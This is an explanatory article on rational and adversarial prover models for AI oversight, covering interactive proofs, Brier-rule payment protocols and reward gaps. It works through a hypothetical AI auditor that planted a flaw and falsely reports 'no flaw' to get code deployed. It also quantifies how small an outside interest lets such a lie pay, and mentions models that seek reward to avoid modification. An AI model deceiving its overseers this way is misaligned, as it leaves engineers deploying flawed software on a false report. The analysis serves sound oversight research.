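# Rational versus adversarial provers as threat models for AI oversight

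## Two assumptions about the AI being checked

Rational provers and adversarial provers are two models of an AI system whose claims a weaker party has to check. Both models come from theoretical computer science, where a *prover* is a powerful party that makes a claim and answers questions about it, and a *verifier* is a weaker party that must decide what to believe. In AI oversight, the prover is the AI, and the verifier is a person or a smaller program that people already trust. A *rational prover* tries only to maximize its reward under the rules of the interaction. An *adversarial prover* may have any goal, so a protocol built for it has to withstand every strategy available to it.

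Such models are needed because some AI work takes too much labour to check in full. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of a language model that drafts a long legal contract. A lawyer could read every passage, but that is a lot of labour for a single training label. More labour may not help either, because, as *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) points out, an answer can have a flaw too subtle for the human judge to notice. Researchers call the search for ways around these problems *scalable oversight*.

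### An audit with a yes and a no

Suppose a company asks an AI whether a program has a hidden flaw, meaning an input that makes the program do something it should never do, such as let a user in without a password. The company's engineers can run the program and read parts of it, but they cannot answer the question alone.

If the AI answers yes, it can give the engineers an input that triggers the flaw, and they can run the program to check. Complexity theorists call this kind of evidence a *witness*, and NP is the class of questions whose yes answers have witnesses that can be checked quickly. The engineers don't need to assume anything about the AI's motives, because they can see whether the input triggers the flaw.

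The AI can support a yes by showing the engineers a failing input, but it can't support a no with a single example. A program that reads one 64-bit number has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take more than 580 years. The AI can report that it found no failing input, or argue that none exists, but the argument may contain an error in a step the engineers never check. So an AI can't get a good program scrapped with a false yes, but it can get a bad one deployed with a false no if the engineers believe it.

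### Soundness against every strategy

Computer scientists worked out in the 1980s how a weak verifier can get reliable answers from a party it does not trust. Two 1985 papers introduced the idea independently. One became *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989). The other, by László Babai, described the interaction as a game between King Arthur and the wizard Merlin. In Babai and Moran's later account (1988), the king recognizes Merlin's superior intellect "but does not trust him". Arthur asks questions that depend on coin tosses, Merlin replies, and at the end Arthur accepts or rejects the claim.

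The standard definition, as Vadhan (2007), in *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge*, states it, asks for a verifier that runs quickly and for two guarantees:

- *Completeness*: if the claim is true, an honest prover gets the verifier to accept it with probability at least 2/3.
- *Soundness*: if the claim is false, the verifier accepts it with probability at most 1/3, whatever strategy the prover follows.

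The numbers 2/3 and 1/3 are arbitrary, because the verifier can repeat the protocol with fresh coin tosses and use the majority result. With 101 repetitions, both kinds of error fall below one in a thousand.

A classic protocol that Vadhan describes shows how to prove a statement about every possible strategy, including strategies nobody has thought of. The prover claims that two networks of points and lines differ in structure, so that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the two, shuffles the labels of its points, sends the prover the shuffled copy and asks which network it came from. A strong enough prover can always tell if the networks differ. If they are the same network under different labels, the shuffled copy contains no information about the coin toss, so any strategy gives the right answer with probability 1/2.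 A prover making a false claim therefore passes two rounds with probability 1/4, which is under the threshold, and forty rounds with probability of about one in a trillion.

That argument does not depend on the prover's aims. Soundness covers every strategy the prover could use, and its aims matter only through the strategy it chooses, so the guarantee holds whatever those aims are. Goldwasser and her co-authors write that the verifier "needs not to trust" the machine it is interacting with, or know its program; it has to trust only its own coin tosses. An adversarial prover in this sense may be hostile, honest, broken or erratic, because the analysis assumes nothing about it.

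Some versions do assume something about the prover's abilities. Vadhan distinguishes soundness against provers with unlimited computing power from soundness against provers that run in polynomial time (theorists' model of feasible computation). The second is weaker and usually relies on cryptography. It limits the prover's computing power but makes no assumption about its goals.

Soundness also protects the verifier only against accepting false claims. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that their definition emphasizes "yes-instances", meaning that nobody has to convince the verifier that a false claim is false. A prover can always make the verifier reject a true claim, for instance by not responding. In the audit, "there is a flaw" and "there is no flaw" therefore need separate protocols, and rejecting the first claim does not establish the second.

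The network protocol does establish a negative answer, that a certain relabelling does not exist. Later theorems, which Vadhan also surveys, extended interactive proofs to every question that a computer can decide with a polynomial amount of memory. In principle, that includes the audit's conclusion that there are no flaws, provided that someone can write down exactly what counts as a flaw, but often no one can. If an engineer has to judge whether each odd behaviour is acceptable, the classical theorems do not cover that part of the computation. Theorists model it as an *oracle*, a source of answers whose inner workings the protocol cannot inspect. Chen, Kalai and Xi give human judgment and external databases such as the web as examples. A protocol can put questions to an oracle, but it should ask few when a person has to spend time answering them.

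### A prover that works for pay

Micali returned to the subject with Pablo Azar, then a graduate student, in *Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012). In the paper's parable, the wizard Merlin has tired of teaching the king for free and now asks for money. Earlier work had to allow for a "good" prover, who submits a correct proof, and a "malicious" one, who tries to pass off a false one. Azar and Micali's prover instead does whatever maximizes his expected payment, so he tells the truth if the truth pays best.

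Arthur has a budget *c* and announces in advance a rule *R* that sets Merlin's reward, somewhere between 0 and *c*, from the record of their conversation. This reward is the *protocol reward*. In the simplest version Merlin sends one message, his answer *y* to a question *x*. Writing *f(x)* for the true answer, the rule has to satisfy

E[*R*(*x*, *f(x)*)] > E[*R*(*x*, *y*)] for every *y* ≠ *f(x)*,

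where E is the average over the coin tosses inside the rule. Arthur must also be able to compute the reward quickly, so in the cases of interest he cannot work out *f(x)* himself and pay for a match. That such rules exist at all is surprising. Azar and Micali built one for counting the solutions of a logical formula, out of the payment schemes that statisticians use to get honest probabilities from forecasters.

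Arthur then adopts the answer without checking it. His protection is the payment rule: as Azar explained in MIT News' *Algorithmic incentives* (2012), "if you cheat, you get less money." In a classical proof, Arthur is protected by being able to catch a cheating prover.

For protocols with several messages and for teams of provers, *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2015) requires that every strategy with the highest expected payment lead the verifier to the correct answer. This property is called *rational soundness*. It must cover every such strategy because a rational prover could tell a lie that tied with the truth for the highest expected payment. The guarantee does not cover strategies that earn slightly less than the maximum, however badly they mislead the verifier.

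Rational soundness treats "yes" and "no" alike. The prover may report either answer, the verifier accepts whichever one is reported, and the payment rule has to favour the true one. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2018) explains that this is why rational proofs do not define completeness and soundness separately. A payment rule that worked for the code audit would cover the troublesome "no" answer in the same protocol as the "yes".

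Azar and Micali say that the correctness of the answer depends on Merlin's computational power as well as his rationality. A prover that wants the reward but miscalculates will give a wrong answer in good faith, and Arthur will believe it. In a classical protocol, the same mistake would most likely lead Arthur to reject the proof, which would waste time but not leave him with a false belief.

### Outside interest

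Rational soundness compares only payments, so it leaves out any benefit the prover gets from how its answer is used. Research on paid forecasters has modelled this benefit. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) observes that the usual payment schemes assume an expert who is indifferent to what people do with the forecast, and that this is often false. In his running example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park if rain is unlikely and rent a banquet hall if it is likely. The local weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. A payment for accuracy gives her a reason to report her honest estimate, but the family connection gives her a reason to overstate the chance of rain. Boutilier writes her total score as the payment plus the benefit she gets from the decision her report leads to.

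The same sum describes a prover. Let *R* be the protocol reward and *B* the prover's *outside interest*: what it gains, measured in units of protocol reward, if the verifier adopts a particular conclusion. The prover's utility is then

*U* = *R* + *B*.

Only differences between conclusions count. A prover that gains the same amount from the verifier's believing "flaw" as from its believing "no flaw" has no reason to prefer either, so one may set the value of the less favoured conclusion to zero and let *B* stand for the advantage of the other. Since the prover usually cannot be certain how the interaction will end, the quantity it maximizes is an expectation. For a strategy *s* that leads the verifier to the favoured conclusion with probability *p(s)*,

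*U(s)* = E[*R* | *s*] + *B* · *p(s)*.

The rational model sets *B* to zero. The second term vanishes and the prover follows the payments.

The adversarial model leaves *B* unrestricted, which amounts to the soundness condition of the 1980s. The reward never exceeds *c*, so it matters less as *B* grows, and in the limit the prover picks whichever strategy makes *p(s)* largest. If the favoured conclusion is false, a verifier who wants protection at every value of *B* needs *p(s)* to be small for every strategy, which is the soundness condition. Soundness also covers provers that have no coherent utility. In Azar and Micali's game, *p(s)* can be 1 for a false answer because Merlin only has to state it, so only the payments deter him.

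In the code audit, *B* is zero if the AI has no stake in the verdict. *B* is positive for the verdict "no flaw" if the AI wants the program deployed, perhaps because it put the flaw there and plans to exploit it. The engineers see the same output in both cases.

### Why a training score does not settle the matter

Research on rational proofs developed around outsourced computing, where a client pays a cloud company or a crowd of online workers for answers. In that setting, *B* = 0 is often a reasonable guess. A company that multiplies matrices for a customer has little reason to care which result the customer believes is correct.

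Reinforcement learning gives some reason to make the same guess about an AI model, but does not establish it. A developer scores the model's outputs and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely, which makes the score resemble *R* and the model resemble a prover that maximizes it. Azar and Micali close by noting that their results don't require a greedy prover, only a process whose output maximizes the reward function, for whatever reason. Training is roughly such a process, though nothing ensures that it reaches the maximum. But an auditor questions the trained model, often in a setting where nobody scores the answer, and training on a score does not establish what the model will aim for there.

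Researchers disagree about what motivations training produces. A July 2026 study by OpenAI with Apollo Research uses the term *reward-seeking* for a model that acts on what it believes its grader rewards. The study notes that such a model may value the grader's approval for its own sake or pursue it to protect some other objective, for example by avoiding modification. The first kind of model is close to a rational prover, while the second has an outside interest from the beginning and pursues reward only as long as doing so serves that interest. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares the prediction that powerful AIs will pursue reward itself with two alternatives, that training instils a patchwork of context-dependent habits or that a model ends up with an almost arbitrary long-term goal. All three are compatible with excellent scores in training, so a developer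 who knows only that the auditing AI scored well does not yet know whether *B* is zero.

An auditor could avoid the question by assuming the AI is adversarial, and there is a good case for doing so when the stakes are high. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) argue that oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any AI model can be trusted. They criticize debate on this ground, because it is a protocol in which two AIs argue for opposing answers and one of them is supposed to be truthful. But they also recount that no efficient protocol can verify arbitrary computations that consult an oracle, even if its soundness need only hold against provers with limited computing power. An auditor who insists on soundness against every strategy may therefore find that no efficient protocol provides it for a given program that relies on human judgment.

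## What a reward-maximizing prover makes possible

Azar and Micali's protocol for counting is the standard example of what an auditor gains by assuming that *B* is zero. It uses a logical formula with *n* variables. An *assignment* makes each variable either true or false, so there are 2ⁿ assignments. An assignment *satisfies* the formula if it makes the formula true. Arthur wants to know how many assignments satisfy the formula. He can test any one of them quickly, but a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ assignments.

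The code audit has the same form if the engineers can recognize the flaw when it occurs. Inputs replace assignments, and running the program replaces evaluating the formula. Claiming "no flaw" then means claiming that the number of inputs that trigger the flaw is zero.

### One number and one random test

Arthur announces the payment rule, and then:

1. Merlin states a count *y*. Let *q* = *y*/2ⁿ be the fraction of assignments that he is claiming.
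2. Arthur picks one assignment by tossing *n* coins and evaluates the formula on it. He writes *b* = 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula and *b* = 0 if it doesn't.
3. Arthur pays Merlin 2 − 2(*b* − *q*)² and adopts *y* as the answer.

Azar and Micali write the payment in a longer but equivalent form. The payment is always at least 0 and at most 2, so Arthur's budget *c* is 2.

Merlin can compute exactly how many assignments satisfy the formula, so the only uncertainty comes from Arthur's coins. If the true fraction of satisfying assignments is *p*, then *b* is 1 with probability *p*, which makes Merlin's count a forecast of Arthur's draw. Arthur can therefore pay him as one would pay a weather forecaster, based on the forecast and the outcome.

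Statisticians call a payment for a stated probability a *proper scoring rule* if its expected value is highest when the speaker states what he believes. It is strictly proper if every other statement earns less on average. Some reasonable-looking payments are not proper. Suppose Arthur paid *q* when the tested assignment satisfied the formula and 1 − *q* when it didn't. The expected payment would be *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), which is linear in *q*, so Merlin would do best by reporting 0 or 1. With *p* = 3/8, an honest report would earn about 0.53 on average, and a report of zero would earn 0.625.

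The *Brier rule*, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 for judging weather forecasts, avoids this by penalizing the square of the error. Its original scores run from −2 to 0, but Chen and colleagues note in their 2015 paper on multiple provers that the rule stays strictly proper when shifted and rescaled. Azar and Micali add 2 so that Merlin never owes Arthur money. A logarithmic rule would also be strictly proper, but it has no lower limit, so no fixed shift could keep Merlin from possibly owing Arthur a huge sum.

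The cost of a wrong count follows from a little algebra. Averaged over Arthur's coins, Merlin's payment is

E[*R*] = 2 − 2[*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²].

The bracket multiplies out to *p* − 2*pq* + *q*², which equals *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)². So

E[*R*] = 2 − 2*p*(1 − *p*) − 2(*p* − *q*)².

Merlin chooses only *q*, which appears only in the last term. Reporting the truth makes that term zero, and any other report lowers his expected reward by 2(*p* − *q*)².

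For example, the formula "*u* and (*v* or *w*)" has three variables, and three of its eight assignments satisfy it, so *p* = 0.375.

| Count Merlin states | Payment if the tested assignment satisfies the formula (chance 3/8) | Payment if it does not (chance 5/8) | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 1.875 | 1.5 |
| 3 (true) | 1.21875 | 1.71875 | 1.53125 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
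| 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.75 |

Merlin's expected payment is 0.03125, or 2 × (1/8)², higher for the truth than for a count of 4. With *n* variables, the margin for an error of one shrinks to 2/4ⁿ, which matters a great deal once Merlin has any outside interest. The table also shows that a single payment reveals little about whether Merlin told the truth, since in five draws out of eight he earns more by saying 0 than by telling the truth.

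### What Arthur saves

Merlin sends only the answer. Azar and Micali describe the accompanying certificate as having length zero, and note that Merlin does no computation beyond finding the count. Arthur tosses *n* coins, evaluates the formula once and does some arithmetic, so his work grows in proportion to the formula's length. In the standard classical interactive proofs for counting, the number of rounds grows with the number of variables.

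Arthur can elicit a count of zero, the troublesome "no flaw" answer in the code audit, as easily as any other count, because the same rule sets the reward for every count.

If Arthur only wants to know whether more than half the assignments satisfy the formula, he can use an even simpler scheme. Merlin says yes or no, and Arthur tests a random assignment and pays him 1 if the result matches his answer. With *p* = 3/8, "no" earns 0.625 in expectation and "yes" earns 0.375. This straight-line payment failed for counting because it pushes Merlin to an extreme, but here the extremes are the only possible answers. *Structural Complexity of Rational Interactive Proofs* (Musatov and Potapov, 2023) proves that one-message rational proofs with messages whose length is logarithmic in the input size can decide exactly the majority questions of this kind, a class called PP.

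This argument works whatever is inside the formula, as long as Arthur can test a random case. The test can be an oracle, such as a person's judgment, and he consults it only once. Chen and colleagues' *How to Avoid Debate*, which requires soundness against every strategy, has the weaker goal of making the number of oracle queries grow more slowly than the computation. Engineers who trusted the assumption that an AI is rational could ask it on what share of inputs a security reviewer would object to the program's behaviour. They would then have the reviewer check one random input, reward the AI by the Brier rule, and accept its figure.

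They could also estimate that share without any AI, by sampling. To get within one percentage point with 95% confidence, they would need up to about 10,000 reviews, and no practical sample would be large enough to establish whether a very rare failure exists. Assuming the prover is rational lets them determine a proportion precisely with one review. An audit in which each judgment depends on the one before is harder to reduce to a single random draw.

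Azar and Micali proved that one message is enough for every problem in #P, the class of counting problems like this one. With any fixed number of rounds, rational proofs decide exactly the *counting hierarchy*, in which the answer to a majority question may depend on the answers to other majority questions. With polynomially many rounds, they decide the problems in PSPACE, those solvable with polynomial memory, as classical proofs do. Theorists think classical proofs can't match the one-message result, because a classical one-message protocol for majority questions would also give short proofs that a formula has no satisfying assignment. That would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes built on NP that most theorists believe has infinitely many distinct levels.

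Using several rounds creates a new incentive to lie, since Merlin might lie early to be asked better-paid questions later. Azar and Micali prevent this by shrinking later payments so much that the total Merlin could still earn is less than the least he would lose by lying now.

### An answer that nobody checks

After paying, Arthur has nothing left to do, and the rules give him no way to reject the answer. He may quickly test, for example, whether *y* is more than half of 2ⁿ, but that only turns the count into a yes or a no. Checking that *y* is the true count would be as hard as solving the original problem. Campanelli and Datta (2024), in *Fiat-Shamir Goes Rational*, remark that the "verifier" in a rational proof is effectively just a "rewarder".

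The protocol requires Arthur to accept Merlin's answer even when he has found a disproof. Suppose Merlin says that no assignment satisfies the formula, and Arthur's random assignment satisfies it. Merlin's payment is 0, but Arthur still records the count as zero. A sensible engineer would override this rule, and the incentives would survive, but the override helps only when the random test hits a failing input. If a program fails on just one 64-bit input, the test will almost certainly miss it. The engineers are then relying entirely on the AI wanting the payment and being able to compute the answer that earns it.

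The protocol also requires Arthur to keep his coin flips secret until Merlin has answered. If Merlin knew the draw in advance, he would state 2ⁿ if *b* would be 1 and 0 otherwise. He would earn the maximum reward of 2 every time, more than the truth earns in the example above.

### Verifiers that read only part of the input

Musatov and Potapov recount that Azar and Micali went on to design rational proofs for verifiers that run in logarithmic time, which is too little to read the whole input. Work since 2024 continues in that direction, mostly for outsourced computing. In *How to Make Rational Arguments Practical and Extractable*, Campanelli, Ganesh and Gennaro (2024) use the example of checking whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of ones to explain why such a verifier cannot have classical soundness. Flipping a single bit changes the answer, and a verifier that skips most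 of the string will probably miss the flip. If the verifier accepts true claims, it must therefore accept some false ones nearly as often.

A partial check can be enough to deter a rational prover, because lying only has to lose it money on average. Campanelli and colleagues build on an earlier protocol for circuits, which are networks of simple operations arranged in layers. The prover states the circuit's output and the two values that went into the last operation. The verifier checks that operation, picks one of the two values at random and repeats the check one layer down, until it reaches an input bit that it can look up. If a false value passes the check, at least one of the two values that produced it must also be false. So with ten layers, the verifier catches a lie with a probability of at least 1 in 1,024. That is far too low for classical soundness, but it gives a lie a definite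 expected cost.

Campanelli and colleagues combined this idea with cryptography that is secure against provers of limited computing power to make what they describe as the first practical scheme of this type for all polynomial-time computations. The verifier's work grows only with the logarithm of the input size. They also found that, without cryptography, no short rational proof for NP claims in general can ensure that lying noticeably lowers the prover's reward.

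Campanelli and Datta tried to remove the back-and-forth from such protocols, so that a prover could send a single message to a payment program on a blockchain. The usual method, the Fiat–Shamir transform, replaces the verifier's coin tosses with a hash of the conversation so far, which looks random but is predictable. They showed that this breaks two established rational protocols. The prover can compute in advance which parts of the input the verifier will look at, choose an input that differs somewhere else, and earn the honest reward for a false answer. Adding a fingerprint of the entire input to the hash stops this attack but not others. Both protocols fail because the prover can predict the verifier's choices, just as the counting protocol would fail if Merlin could see Arthur's coins.

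*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) makes more modest use of the rational assumption. It describes a way for a customer to check whether a cloud provider really ran the model it advertises. The provider first commits to every internal value of the run, so that it cannot change them later. The customer then picks a random output of the network and follows a random path back to the original query, recomputing each value along the way from the values that feed into it. If any step doesn't match the advertised model's weights, the customer rejects the answer.

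The evidence takes milliseconds to produce, while a full cryptographic proof takes minutes. In tests on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, a language model, the check caught every substitute model that behaved very differently, and the forgeries the team tried failed. The guarantee is still weaker than that of a full proof. Anchuri and colleagues recommend the scheme for audits, for customers who send many queries, and for providers who face penalties if caught. Unlike Arthur, this customer can reject. But the check establishes only which model produced an answer, so engineers who used it on their code audit would learn that they had reached the right AI but nothing more about the flaw.

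### Payment and training reward

A developer could use Arthur's payment rule, unchanged, as the reward in reinforcement learning. As far as the maximum is concerned, the mathematics doesn't change. Expected reward is the same function of the output whether Arthur pays it or a training program computes it, so the truthful output maximizes it in both cases.

Developers already train language models on the Brier rule. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model give an answer together with its confidence *q* that the answer was right. The reward was the answer's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the squared difference between that score and *q*. A model gains nothing under this rule by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence to avoid the penalty. If an answer is right with probability *p* and the model reports *q* = *p*, the expected reward is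 *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², so the answer most likely to be right has the highest expected reward. This would not hold with a logarithmic penalty, because an answer with an even chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would get 0.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents, this reward cut the average gap between the model's confidence and its success rate to 0.03, from 0.37 under a reward for correctness alone. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% with this reward and 63.0% with the correctness-only reward. On subjects outside the training data, the gap was 0.21, compared with 0.46 under the correctness-only reward. Damani and colleagues computed the reward using the correct answers, which Arthur doesn't have. Training on forecasts is closer to Arthur's situation, because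 the trainer sees a single outcome of each event and never its probability.

A trained model resembles a reward-maximizing prover less closely when the training algorithm changes the reward before acting on it. GRPO, a common training algorithm, samples several outputs for the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result determines how strongly training reinforces each output. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) tested this on simulated yes-or-no events in 20 categories, each with its own true probability, using a logarithmic scoring rule as the reward. Stating the true probability would have earned the highest average reward, but the model learned to state the highest available probability for every category above one half and the lowest for every category below it. When they removed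 the division by the standard deviation, the average error fell from 0.239 to 0.002. They saw the same contrast when they trained a language model to predict the results of gene-editing experiments.

The division does damage because it rescales different outcomes by different amounts. When a model leans towards high probabilities, its scores vary widely if the event doesn't happen, so the division shrinks the penalties for overconfidence more than the rewards for being right. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to events with many possible outcomes. In its large-group approximation, training pulls the model towards probabilities proportional to each outcome's true probability divided by the spread of scores under that outcome. If an event's true probability is 0.7 and scores spread three times as widely when it doesn't happen, training pulls the model towards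 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1) = 0.875. In both studies, how often the model picked the right outcome barely changed, so a developer who looked only at that figure could easily miss the distortion.

Ye and colleagues also split a forecaster's loss into an *information gap*, from evidence it failed to find, and a *reporting gap*, from stating something other than what its evidence supports. Azar and Micali's Merlin has no information gap because he has unlimited computing power. An actual model has both gaps, and a proper scoring rule rewards it for closing either. So even a model that reports what it believes can give the engineers a false "no flaw" because it didn't look hard enough.

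A policy shaped by reward also does not have to aim at reward. Merlin, the prover in a rational proof, learns the reward rule, works out which answer earns the highest reward and gives it, whereas training only makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), a study of proof protocols between neural networks, leaves training provers on rational proofs to future work.

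## How large an outside interest breaks the guarantee

The counting protocol gives Arthur the right answer if Merlin's outside interest *B* is zero. An audit designer can't be sure that *B* is exactly zero, so they need to know how large it can get before Merlin gains by lying. That depends on how much reward Merlin loses by lying, which the designer can calculate from the payment rule without knowing anything about him.

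### The reward gap

Take a single input *x*. Let *R\**(*x*) be the highest expected reward that any strategy earns on it, and let *R*(*x*, *a*) be the highest expected reward among strategies that lead the verifier to the answer *a*. For a wrong answer, the difference between the two is the price of that lie. The *reward gap* Δ is the lowest such price over all inputs of a given size and all wrong answers:

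Δ = min [*R\**(*x*) − *R*(*x*, *a*)].

Campanelli and colleagues state the gap this way, but many papers state its inverse and call it the *utility gap*. In the 2018 paper by Chen and colleagues, a protocol with a utility gap of *u* makes a prover lose at least 1/*u* for misleading the verifier, so a utility gap of 10 gives a stronger guarantee than one of 1,000. Usage can vary even within a paper. In *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs* (2017), Chen, McCauley and Singh describe exponential gaps as the weakest guarantee, but in a footnote they call a protocol robust if its utility gap is large. The notation differs too, since the 2018 paper uses *B* for the budget and *c* for the prover's answer.

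Now suppose the prover favours an answer that happens to be false. If it tells the truth, it earns *R\**(*x*) and nothing else. If it misleads the verifier with probability ε, it gains at most ε*B* from its outside interest. Campanelli and colleagues note that it also loses at least εΔ in reward. So

*U*(truth) − *U*(lie) ≥ ε(Δ − *B*).

As long as *B* is below Δ, the right-hand side is positive for every ε, so telling the truth is the prover's best choice on every input, and lying only occasionally doesn't help. (If the favoured answer is true, the reward and the outside interest both favour honesty.) Once *B* exceeds Δ, the prover may gain by lying on some input. It gains only if the wrong answer it favours is one that loses it little reward, so it is worth calculating a separate gap for each answer.

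### When the prover lies on every input

If *B* is larger than the budget *c*, no payment rule helps. Rewards lie between 0 and *c*, and the verifier adopts whatever answer it is given, so

*U*(favoured answer) ≥ *B* > *c* ≥ *U*(any other answer),

and the prover gives its favoured answer on every input.

The argument works for any question and any payment rule with bounded payments, so it also covers rational proofs not yet invented. If payments run from −1 to 1, as in the 2015 paper on multiple provers, *c* is the width of that range, 2. The argument also requires a verifier that never rejects an answer. Chen and colleagues adopt this as a convention and remark that it doesn't change which questions have rational proofs. The convention is harmless if *B* is zero, but it lets the prover choose the verdict if *B* is above *c*.

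The budget is only an upper limit on how much outside interest a protocol can survive. Many protocols fail completely well before that.

### A stake in "yes"

Azar and Micali use the counting protocol to answer the question "do at least half the assignments satisfy the formula?" Merlin states a count, and Arthur records "yes" if it is at least half of 2ⁿ. Suppose Merlin gains *B* if Arthur records "yes", and the true fraction *p* is below one half. Merlin's cheapest lie is to state exactly half. Under the Brier rule that costs him 2(1/2 − *p*)², so he lies if

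*p* > 1/2 − √(*B*/2).

| Outside interest *B* | Share of the budget (*c* = 2) | True fractions for which Merlin falsely says "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.01% | 0.49 to 0.5 |
| 0.02 | 1% | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| 0.18 | 9% | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| 0.32 | 16% | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| above 0.5 | above 25% | everything below 0.5 |

An outside interest worth 1% of the budget is enough to corrupt the answer in a fifth of the range where the true answer is "no". This happens because the penalty is the square of the error, so a small lie barely reduces the prover's reward. An interest worth just over a quarter of the budget corrupts the answer on every input.

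Arthur can't protect himself by distrusting counts of exactly half. If the true fraction is 0.45 and *B* is 0.02, Merlin can state any fraction from 0.5 up to almost 0.55 and still gain more than he loses.

The simpler scheme, in which Merlin only says yes or no and earns 1 if a random test agrees with him, is more resistant to an outside interest. A false "yes" costs him (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*, which is proportional to the distance from one half rather than to its square. With *B* = 0.02, he lies only if the true fraction is between 0.49 and 0.5, and he lies on every input only if *B* exceeds 1, the whole budget. (The scheme can't handle a fraction of exactly one half, where both answers earn the same.) So when an auditor only needs a yes or a no, asking for the full count reduces what Merlin loses by lying.

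The counting protocol works poorly for the code audit. "No flaw" means a count of zero, and if a fraction *p* of inputs trigger the flaw, reporting zero lowers the AI's expected reward by 2*p*². For a flaw that affects one input in a thousand, that is two millionths of a unit. If the AI has an outside interest of *B* = 0.02 in reporting "no flaw", it will hide any flaw that affects fewer than one input in ten.

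### Lies too small to notice

The gap is far smaller than any of these figures because it is the smallest amount Merlin can lose by lying. A formula with 20 variables has 2²⁰, or about a million, assignments. If Merlin misstates the count by one, he loses 2/4²⁰ units of reward, or about 1.8 × 10⁻¹². If one unit were worth a million dollars, he would lose about two millionths of a dollar. If a program reads one 64-bit number and fails on just one input, he loses about 6 × 10⁻³⁹ units by saying "no flaw".

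Chen and colleagues commented in 2017 that exponentially small gaps don't lead to meaningful protocols. A verifier that asks random questions can still get honest answers from perfectly rational provers, but only through exponentially small changes in their expected payment. Anyone relying on such a protocol has to believe that *B* is zero to at least a dozen decimal places.

Arthur can catch larger lies by testing more random assignments, but for the smallest lies he would do better to try every assignment once. If the true fraction *p* is near one half, *N* random tests estimate it with a standard error of about 0.5/√*N*. To tell *p* from a claimed *q*, the error must be smaller than the distance between them, so Arthur needs on the order of 1/(*p* − *q*)² tests. With 400 tests, a claim of 0.5 is two standard errors away from a true fraction of 0.45. With 20 variables, a lie that is off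 by one assignment would take around 10¹² tests to catch, a million times the number of assignments.

Merlin's expected loss, 2(*p* − *q*)², is therefore roughly the inverse of the number of tests needed to expose him, so the lies with the smallest loss are the hardest to find by sampling. Claims of exactly zero are an exception because a single failing input refutes them, but finding one still takes about 1/*p* tests.

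### Paying for a proof of "yes"

In their 2018 paper, Chen and colleagues describe a protocol with a much larger gap. It applies to questions whose "yes" answers have checkable proofs:

1. The prover says yes or no. If it says yes, it also sends a proof.
2. If the answer is no, the verifier pays 1/2 and the interaction ends.
3. If the answer is yes, the verifier checks the proof and pays 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

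Suppose that a correct proof always passes and a false claim passes with probability at most 1/3. If the true answer is yes, a prover earns 1 for saying yes and 1/2 for saying no, so lying lowers its reward by 1/2. If the true answer is no, a prover earns 1/2 for saying no and at most 1/3 on average for saying yes, so lying lowers its expected reward by at least 1/6. With a budget of 1, the gap between honest and dishonest rewards is therefore at least 1/6 for inputs of any size.

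As the protocol is written, the verifier always adopts the prover's answer, even a "yes" whose proof fails. This is safe only if the prover has no incentive other than payment. A prover with a stake above 1/2 in "yes" can send a worthless proof, lose the whole payment and still be better off.

A cautious verifier would instead refuse any "yes" whose proof fails and record the question as unresolved. A false "yes" then succeeds at most one time in three. If the verifier demands thirteen independent proofs and accepts only if all of them pass, the chance falls below one in a million. This is classical soundness, and its error bound doesn't depend on *B*, which affects only whether the prover tries.

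The change doesn't deter a false "no", because a "no" comes without a proof that could fail. If the true answer is yes, the prover earns 1 by saying so and 1/2 + *B* by denying it. Once *B* exceeds 1/2, the prover earns more from a false "no", and the verifier always accepts it. The verifier could raise that threshold by paying less than 1/2 for "no", but not above *c* as long as it accepts every "no".

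In the code audit, a false "yes" never passes, because the engineers test the input that the AI supplies. The engineers are therefore safe at any value of *B* if the AI wants the program scrapped, but only while *B* is below 1/2 if it wants the program deployed. They need to ask which verdict the AI might favour as well as how strongly.

Some questions have checkable proofs for both answers. For these, Azar and Micali describe a protocol in which Merlin gives an answer with its proof, and Arthur pays him 1 if the proof passes and 0 otherwise. They add that an occasional faulty check doesn't matter, because Arthur trusts Merlin to give a correct proof. If Arthur doesn't trust him, he can refuse every answer whose proof fails, and then a false answer doesn't become more likely to succeed as *B* grows. But Arthur is then relying on two classical proofs, and the payment only gives Merlin a reason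 to take part.

### Many questions, many provers

Large audits usually consist of many small questions, and this shrinks the gap. In a second protocol from the 2018 paper, the prover answers γ questions of the kind above and an overall question whose answer follows from them. The verifier checks whether the prover's overall answer follows from its other answers. If it does, the prover receives the average of the γ individual payments; otherwise, it receives −1.

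Suppose the engineers split their program into 100 modules, only one of which has a flaw, and ask the AI about each. An honest AI earns 1 for the flawed module and 1/2 for each of the others, an average of 0.505. If it says "no flaw" for every module, it averages 0.5. Lying lowers its average reward by only 1/200, but it may gain as much from getting the program approved as it would have if the engineers had asked a single question.

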